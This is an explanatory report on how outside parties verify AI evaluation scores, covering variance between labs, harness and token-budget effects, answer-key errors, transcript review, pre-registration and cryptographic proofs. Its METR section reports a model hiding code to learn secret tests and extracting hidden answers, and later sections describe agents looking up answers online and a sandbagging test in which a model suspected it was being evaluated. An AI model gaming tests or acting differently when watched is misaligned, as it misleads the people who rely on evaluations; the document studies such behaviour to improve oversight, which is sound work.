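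One contested claim was that Claude represents a distressed user as Russian before the word "vodka" appears. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those early positions. The experiment that replaced "vodka" with "champagne" supports the NLA on this point. The J-lens may have missed the concept because the investigator saw only one layer, or because the model did not represent it in a form ready to be verbalized. Alternatively, the language of the reply may already have been set, and the NLA's verbalizer may have supplied the idea of a Russian user.

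The best second instrument shares as little as possible with the first. Gurnee and colleagues used such an instrument to check a J-lens result on arithmetic. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The researchers collected activations from many calculations in which the first step gave 21 and many in which it gave some other number. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activation, one layer at a time. This changed the answer at about the depth where the J-lens had shown 21. The same procedure for 42 changed the answer at a later depth, also in line with the lens.

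These averages do not depend on the unembedding matrix or on a model that writes explanations, so they are unlikely to share the errors of either tool. Nanda considers the result significant corroboration. Arithmetic is one of the two tests that failed on his Qwen model, so for this claim the second instrument on Claude provides better evidence than the rebuild does. The check requires two sets of prompts for which the researchers know what the model has worked out. They can know this for a sum but not for whether the model suspects it is being evaluated, so the check is hard to extend to evaluation awareness.

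## What happens when a second party reruns or rescores a test

Many tests of AI systems need only a model's output, so a second party can repeat them without rebuilding the instrument. Someone who doubts a coding score for Claude can give Claude the same problems again, if the test's owner shares them. When the two scores differ, the checker must work out how much of the gap chance could explain and what caused the rest.

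### Two kinds of spread

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, splits the spread of results into two parts. Repeats within one laboratory vary a little. Laboratories also differ in staff, equipment and habits, so each one's results cluster around a slightly different average. The two parts add up as variances, which are squared standard deviations:

σ_R² = σ_r² + σ_L²

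Here σ_r (repeatability) is the spread of one laboratory's repeated results, σ_L is the spread of the laboratories' averages, and σ_R (reproducibility) is the expected spread when every result comes from a different laboratory.

Take an invented coding test, scored from 0 to 100, with a spread of 3 points within a laboratory and 6 points between laboratories:

σ_R = √(3² + 6²) = √45 ≈ 6.7

Two results from the same bell-shaped distribution differ by less than about 2.8 standard deviations 95 percent of the time. Repeats at one laboratory may therefore differ by up to about 8 points, and results from two laboratories by up to about 19. A 12-point gap would be suspicious between repeats at one laboratory but unremarkable between two laboratories.

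Repeating a test more times in each laboratory does little to narrow the expected gap between laboratories' results. If each laboratory averaged nine runs, the spread within each would shrink from 3 points to 1, but the 6-point spread between laboratories would remain, so the expected gap would fall only from 19 points to 17. A developer that runs a test many times and publishes a narrow margin of error may have measured only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

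In AI testing, many differences between laboratories result from decisions, such as which successes to count or how long a model may work, though the standard treats such differences as accidental. A checker can change one of these decisions and measure how much the score moves. Several evaluators have published results that allow this comparison.

### Which successes count

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a programming environment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes.

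METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50 percent chance on an 8-hour task and an 80 percent chance on a 2-hour one.

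An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the initial estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting the test.

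Review made an even larger difference for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

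| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same data. The interval for the standard rule contains neither of the other estimates. METR's intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for the choice of scoring rule.

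The standard rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, makes sense for measuring whether the model did the task. But it can understate what the model is able to do, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several long tasks that matter most for a model at this level.

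METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it regards all values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR built this instrument, so its own review is not a second-party check. An outside group with the transcripts could rescore the suspicious runs and measure how often its verdicts match METR's. It could also look for cheating that METR missed, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. But rescoring can't establish what the model would have done without the loophole. To learn that, someone has to repair the task and run the model again. Even then, the result may depend on how the instructions are worded, since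 METR believes that instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score reflects how efficiently a model plays compared with human testers.

OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which summarises earlier text instead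 of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

OpenAI was a second party here, but it had an obvious interest in a higher score. Because it changed both settings, its two headline figures do not show how much each one contributed. It also set the limit on the record at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, which it says made little difference for these games.

ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself, on a newer OpenAI model and on games that are not public. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

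| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort on both, the gap is 36 points.

The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores with the adapter are already close to 100. A laboratory that used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters on this test. This difference violates the simple variance formula's assumption that a laboratory's habits shift all its results by a similar amount.

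Oddly, the model did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize lists one score for each combination, so readers cannot tell whether a repeat would reverse the order. Checking would be expensive, since the 12 results in the table cost about $358,500 in total and the cheapest cost more than $17,000.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Mixing scores from the two causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a large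 improvement, but much of the apparent gap came from the difference in harnesses.

A shared harness can also be unfair. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it may handicap them more than models trained differently. The Provider Adapter avoids this handicap but makes the result harder to inspect, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning the model carries from one move to the next.

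Changing the software makes much less difference in some tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, a framework of its own, to Inspect, a widely used one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. It compared five models on the same set of tasks in both frameworks:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
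|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The confidence intervals for each pair overlap heavily, but this is weak evidence that the scores agree, because the intervals allow for a different choice of tasks and here the tasks were identical. When METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by a third. A second party that reruns a test should use the same items and compare the results item by item, because comparing only the totals can hide a real difference.

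METR also enlarged and revised its set of tasks, and the frameworks agreed closely on the new set. The time horizon of o3, for example, was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The choice of tasks mattered more. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes on the old version of the test to 214 on the new one, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. All these figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

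### How much the model may spend

A test also limits how many tokens an agent may use. When an agent reaches the limit, the run ends, and an unfinished task usually counts as a failure. This affects long tasks most, so a low limit can make a model look unable to do work that it could have finished with more tokens.

AISI has studied this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that performance would probably keep rising beyond 100 million tokens.

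No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A laboratory that stopped at 10 million tokens would report that no model could carry out the attack, while one that allowed 100 million would report that some could. Neither laboratory would have made a mistake, and each could repeat its result many times.

For some older models, part of the rise may be due to chance. AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview had about ten runs over the whole range, so this doubt does not apply to them.

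The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI calculates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. For the most capable models, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, a 60 percent steeper trend would mean it doubled every two and a half months.

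AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for its long-running comparison. Without a limit, the newest models succeed so often on the longest tasks that nobody can calculate a time horizon. The low limit makes results comparable between models, but it understates what each can do.

A checker can find out whether a small token budget explains a low score by raising the budget. If the score stays flat, the checker has to look for another explanation. AISI raised the budget on HealthBench, a healthcare test, and every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

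The model may also have changed, even when its name has not. In AISI's first test of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development, completed it in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The success on Cooling Tower supports this, but the change from three to six could easily be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

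### Mistakes in the answer key

A second party that uses the same answer key will reproduce every mistake in it. FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how many mistakes a carefully made test can contain. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch compares that answer with the key.

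In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the set, and Epoch released a corrected version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes to the main set, called Tiers 1–3, and to the hardest problems, called Tier 4:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
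| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems afterwards | 295 | 43 |

The review affected 147 of 350 problems (42 percent). If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the agency Digital Applied, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. This is plausible because a wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer. If the article is right, the original comparisons between models were more reliable than the original scores.

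Few outsiders could have found these errors, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. OpenAI, whose models Epoch tests, can see far more. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in the main set. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

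The agreement gave OpenAI the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it was to receive only the problems, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose solutions no AI developer had seen. Epoch at first did not disclose OpenAI's role to the public or to many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It later acknowledged that it should have been more open. After the June correction, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the test.

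The 50 withheld solutions make it possible to check whether OpenAI trained a model on the 250 solutions it owned. Such a model should do much better on those 250 problems than on the other 50. But the check can detect only a large effect, because a model that truly solves half the problems in each group would often show a gap of up to 15 percentage points by chance. The two groups would also need to be equally difficult. And because OpenAI has the text of all 300 problems, it could have prepared a model for them in some other way that this check would miss.

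An outsider who wants to rescore FrontierMath therefore depends on Epoch or OpenAI. The correction shows that the maker of a secret test can find and admit many errors, which is to Epoch's credit. But the errors had been in the set since its first release, and developers and journalists had already quoted the scores.

### Two companies test each other's models

On 27 August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests for behaviour such as flattering the user, resisting shutdown and helping with misuse, and for the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI (2025) presented the exchange as a way to keep testing each company's models against new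 and challenging scenarios.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models. The results therefore describe the models more than the products customers use, where filters may block a harmful answer.

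VentureBeat reports that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. This agreement is stronger evidence than a simple rerun would be, because the companies had developed their tests separately. But it is based on only six models, which differ in many ways besides whether they reason.

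This design is good at finding weaknesses that a developer has overlooked. A company may have trained its models to avoid the failures that its tests look for, so the models may do well on those tests without being safer in general. A competitor's tests are less likely to have this flaw, and the competitor has less reason to overlook a bad result.

The exchange was less suited to finding faults in the tests, because Anthropic and OpenAI each ran tests they had built themselves. If Anthropic's test had rated o3 as safe and an OpenAI test had rated it as unsafe, the disagreement could have come from the questions, the harness, the budget or the scoring, and nobody could have told which.

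A fuller design would separate these causes by having both companies run both sets of tests on all six models, for 24 combinations. If o3 got the same score on a test whoever ran it, the staff and set-up could not explain a disagreement, and the test itself would be the more likely cause. However, the companies would have to share their private tests, and each could then train its models to pass the other's.

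### Governments run the same test

Joint exercises by government institutes come closer to what ISO 5725 describes, because several laboratories run the same test on the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could materially change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

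An open-weight model suits this purpose, because every institute can load the same weights and rule out a silent change by the provider. The institutes can also estimate the spread between laboratories, provided that each runs the test several times. Suppose three institutes each run a test four times and get average scores of 58, 64 and 70. The standard deviation of the averages is 6 points. If repeats within an institute vary by 3 points, part of that spread is ordinary noise, which the institutes can subtract:

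σ_L = √(6² − 3²/4) ≈ 5.8

This estimate is very rough because it comes from only three institutes. The true spread of the averages could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 points. With eight institutes and the same observed spread, the range would narrow to between 4 and 12 points. A comparison between two laboratories, the most that AI tests usually get, is an even weaker guide to what a third would find.

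The institutes also have to decide how much to standardise. If they all use the same harness, budget and scoring program, a large spread in scores points to mistakes in running the test or to settings that nobody wrote down. A small spread would show that the instructions are clear, but any wrong answers in the key would still affect every institute's scores. If each institute builds its own harness, the spread also includes the effect of choices like those that separated ARC Prize's two scores. That spread is closer to what a reader needs to know when a single laboratory publishes a score.

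## Records and proofs that can be checked without rerunning the test

Someone who cannot rerun an AI test because it costs too much or its questions are secret can still examine what the tester publishes, which is usually a description of the method and sometimes transcripts of the runs. A few experimental systems also provide a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular score.

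### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. Unlike a score, it can show how the agent reached the right answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency NIST, checked its transcripts for cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string, some agents had searched the internet for the string or for a walkthrough. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses old bugs from open-source software, some had looked up a newer version of the code with the bug already fixed.

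CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that has language models read them. CAISI (2025) describes how it works:

1. A reviewer model receives the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. It also gets a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what counts and what does not, and a category for anything else.
2. The reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also flag that the cheating led directly to the solution.
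3. Three different models review each transcript, and the tool combines their scores. CAISI's published results count cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

CAISI found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of Cybench transcripts and 0.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. GPT-5 solved Cybench challenges by searching the internet in three cases, and o3 did so in one. CAISI found no such cases for the other models, but it ran some models more often than others, so the counts are not a fair comparison. Rates this low hardly affect an average score, but they matter more when the cheating is concentrated in a few important tasks, as METR found when it rescored GPT-5.6 Sol.

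The tool's false alarms are fairly easy to catch, because a person can check the messages that the reviewer cited, but missed cases are harder to find. For example, if two reviewers report cheating with a confidence of 7 and the third sees nothing, which counts as zero, the average is 4.7 and the case falls below the cut-off. CAISI found that the tool detected shortcuts more reliably when the reviewers knew the intended solution. Test makers would have to supply these solutions, and CAISI suggests that they do so only on request, to keep the answers out of training data.

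To estimate how much cheating the tool misses, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If they read n transcripts and find no cheating, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean transcripts, the tool could still be missing cheating in 1 percent of the transcripts it passes, three times the rate CAISI found on Cybench. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean transcripts. Measuring detection with planted cases takes less work. For instance, evaluators can tell an agent to look up the answer and count how often the reviewers notice. CAISI concludes that evaluators still need better tools and practices to make such reviews reliable.

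Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. An agent that refuses a task, or whose tools fail, may score zero just as an agent that lacks the skill would. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* looks for refusals and faults in tool use.

Checking some tests also requires the model's private reasoning. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove the ability being tested or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not sandbagging. But its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of these samples, compared with none in the control condition, so it may have answered correctly because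 it suspected a test. OpenAI gives Apollo and METR access to this reasoning, but other readers have to rely on their account of it.

### What a report has to state

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, published in May 2026, asks evaluators to begin with the claim they want to support. To show what a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should attack as hard as a real adversary would. The report should then cover six things:

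- **Claim:** which of these three purposes the test serves.
- **Content:** enough about the tasks for readers to see which skills or failures they test.
- **System:** the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness and any safeguards.
- **Budget:** the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the time and the cost.
- **Elicitation:** what the evaluators did to get the model to perform at its best.
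- **Validity checks:** how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken problems and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

If a score is still rising at the largest budget, the playbook says to report it as a lower bound. It also recommends giving the expected cost per success when attempts can be repeated. For example, an attack that works 5 percent of the time and costs $20 per attempt costs an average of $400 per success, which may be cheap for a criminal.

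OpenAI has an interest in these rules because outsiders test its models. Its emphasis on strong harnesses will tend to raise its models' scores, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. Higher scores don't always help OpenAI, since a higher score on a hacking test can make a model harder to release. A more serious weakness is that the playbook lets evaluators omit details for security or confidentiality reasons but doesn't specify who decides.

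The playbook also does not cover tests of misalignment, which check whether a model tends to act against the wishes of its users or developers. OpenAI says more work is needed to understand how the harness affects these tests. The playbook therefore offers little direct guidance to evaluators who want to stage a blackmail scenario or measure a model's unspoken suspicion.

An earlier standard covers a much narrower field in more detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with examples of good reporting. They found that existing reports often contain too little information for outsiders to judge the quality of a test. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and readers can use them to grade a finished report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*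 (2025) uses them to grade three reports from spring 2025. The developers wrote those reports before the standard existed, so any gaps do not show that they would have refused to follow it.

A report can meet every criterion and still be wrong, because the criteria cover only what the tester discloses. For example, readers cannot tell from a report whether the tester ran the test ten times and described only the best run.

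### Fixing the plan in advance

Choosing the best of several results can inflate a score, much as choosing the best thresholds produced false coincidences in Levine's simulation. If a developer tries ten equally good harness settings and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the true value on average. A reader who sees only that score and its margin of error cannot correct for the nine unreported scores.

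Advance registration limits this freedom. Before the test, the tester deposits a dated plan that nobody can alter afterwards. The plan specifies the model version, the test items, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the reasons for excluding a run. It also sets out which comparison will decide the question and what result would count against the claim. The tester may still analyse the data in other ways, but readers can tell which analyses came later. A standing rule also limits the tester's freedom to some extent. METR already counted cheating as failure, so it could not simply choose the one it preferred from its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

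Registration is easier to abuse in AI testing than in medicine, because an AI developer can run a test overnight and register its "plan" in the morning, while a drug company cannot treat hundreds of patients in secret before registering a trial. To prevent this, a second party can keep the test items from the developer until the plan is public, or the developer can register before the model has finished training. The registry should also keep every plan public, including those that never led to a published result. Otherwise, a developer could register several plans and report only the one that worked.

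### Publishing a hash before the result

A tester can use a cryptographic hash to commit to a plan, a prediction or a set of questions before revealing it. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash.

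The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester completes the file and adds a long random string r.
2. The tester computes h = H(file, r) and publishes h somewhere with a reliable date.
3. The tester runs the test.
4. The tester releases the file and r. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with h.

The random string prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a predicted score between 0 and 100, to one decimal place, there would be just 1,001 possible files, and anyone could hash them all to find the match.

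A matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published and has not changed since, but not that it was the only file the tester hashed. Someone who wants to appear to have predicted four yes-or-no results can publish 16 hashes, one for each possible combination, and later reveal only the file with the correct prediction. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes the tester published.

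Hashes also help with tests that have to stay secret. A test owner could hash each problem separately and publish the hashes. Outsiders could then pick a few problems at random for an expert to inspect under a confidentiality agreement, and the expert could use the hashes to confirm that the owner had not swapped them for better ones. Epoch's review of FrontierMath affected 42 percent of the problems. A random sample of 12 problems from the original set would have had less than a 1 in 600 chance of missing all the affected ones, though the expert would still have needed to recognise the errors.

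### Proving a score without revealing the model

Hashing fixes a file but doesn't show that anyone used it. A zero-knowledge proof can go further. It lets someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly while keeping some of the inputs secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to model testing, with the model's weights as the secret. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Their method has five steps:

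1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the model's calculation is right. A set-up program then produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the normal way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, the developer uses the proving key and the secret weights to create a proof. The proof includes a hash of the weights.
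4. A reader checks each proof with the verification key, confirms that the hash is the same throughout, and calculates the score from the outputs.
5. Later, a customer can pick an answer they received and challenge the developer to prove that the same model produced it.

In symbols, the third step is:

Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π, which contains H(W) and y

Here pk is the proving key, W the weights, H(W) their hash, x the question, y the model's output and π the proof. A developer who does not want to publish the outputs can add another proof that combines them and reveals only the score.

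Checking a proof is cheap but creating one is very expensive, as these measurements by South and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters | Time to create one proof | Time to check it | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

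The language model took about 20 times as long as the image generator despite having fewer parameters, partly because it performs about four times as many operations. Its proof took 46 minutes and covers a single token, so an answer of 100 tokens needs 100 proofs, which the developer can create in parallel. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one token from a model with 8 billion parameters would take nearly three years. This is a rough extrapolation from 2024 figures, and faster proof systems were already in development. South and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required ruled out frontier models.

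Developers can reduce the burden of producing proofs by answering customers immediately and creating the proofs later, or only when challenged. Random challenges would catch a developer who often substitutes a cheaper model, but one who does so for only 1 percent of answers would escape detection in 100 random challenges 37 percent of the time.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

Secure hardware is much faster, but the reader has to trust the company that made it. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed and encrypted area that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when the developer will not share the weights and the auditor will not share the questions:

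1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that covers both, so the developer and the auditor can check what they are dealing with.
3. The developer encrypts the model and sends it to the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. Neither can read what the other sends.
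4. The enclave computes hashes of the model and the test, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. A signed record linking the hashes to the score goes into a public log.

When customers use the model later, it can run in another enclave that starts only if the model's hash matches the log. Each answer comes with its own signed record.

The Cambridge team tried this on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. That is 32,000 times as many as South's language model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests:

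| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on academic questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10 percent compared with an ordinary processor, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics chip. The paper's summary puts the enclave at 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, but the figures in the table put it at about 48 times, and 21.7 is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable graphics chip to cost as little as five times the normal amount. In 2025, such enclaves could not span several chips, which limited model size.

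To fit the model into the enclave, the team compressed it by storing each weight with only 4 bits. The compressed model's accuracy was more than 7 points lower than the full-size model's, which the team attributes to the compression and to a shorter context. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full-size one, but not that the two behave alike. A developer could therefore test the compressed version, sell the full one, and hold a valid certificate that doesn't cover the model customers use.

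Security researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. An auditor can repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so a reader needs to trust only one of them. But the model's weights would then be exposed if any one enclave failed.

### A correct calculation of the wrong thing

These methods can rule out invented scores, altered questions and swapped models, but they can't show that a test measures what its makers say it measures. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If Epoch had proved its original FrontierMath scores, for example, the proofs would have been valid even though a program had marked correct answers wrong.

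Records and proofs could support only part of the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16 percent of destructive coding transcripts. Anthropic could use hashes to show that it had fixed the transcripts and the grading rule beforehand. A zero-knowledge proof or an enclave could in principle confirm that the tool produced its explanations from Claude's activations. But even with a valid proof, an explanation that mentions a test might be the verbalizer's own guess.

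A proof also covers only what its makers put into it. A hash of a model's weights doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters around the model, and it doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions. To check that, someone would have to hash the training data as well and prove that training on it produced the model, which takes much more computation than running a test.

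### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement called the R&D Automation Index, for which few of these checks are yet possible. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings, based on Slack messages and other internal records.

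More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. The press did not report this consistently. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude also collaborates on about 90 percent of the work, which sounds like a separate category. Mint reports that the 90 percent includes the 26 percent that Claude drives, so collaboration alone makes up roughly two thirds of the work.

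Anthropic calls the index a prototype. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. An outsider who wanted to check the figure would need to know at least four things:

- **The unit of work.** A hundred small bug fixes and one new training method could count as 101 tasks or as equal amounts of researchers' time, with very different results.
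- **The choice of records.** Some work leaves few traces in Slack, and people may describe Claude's share generously or forget to mention it.
- **The rating procedure.** This includes the instructions to the rating model, its version, and whether the same version rated the work from February and August.
- **The error rate.** People who know the work should rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic could then report how often they disagree about the line between AL3 and AL4.

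Errors at that line could change the result a great deal. Suppose the true share of AL4 work is 15 percent, and the rating model recognises 90 percent of it but also mistakes 15 percent of the remaining work for AL4. The index would then be:

0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26

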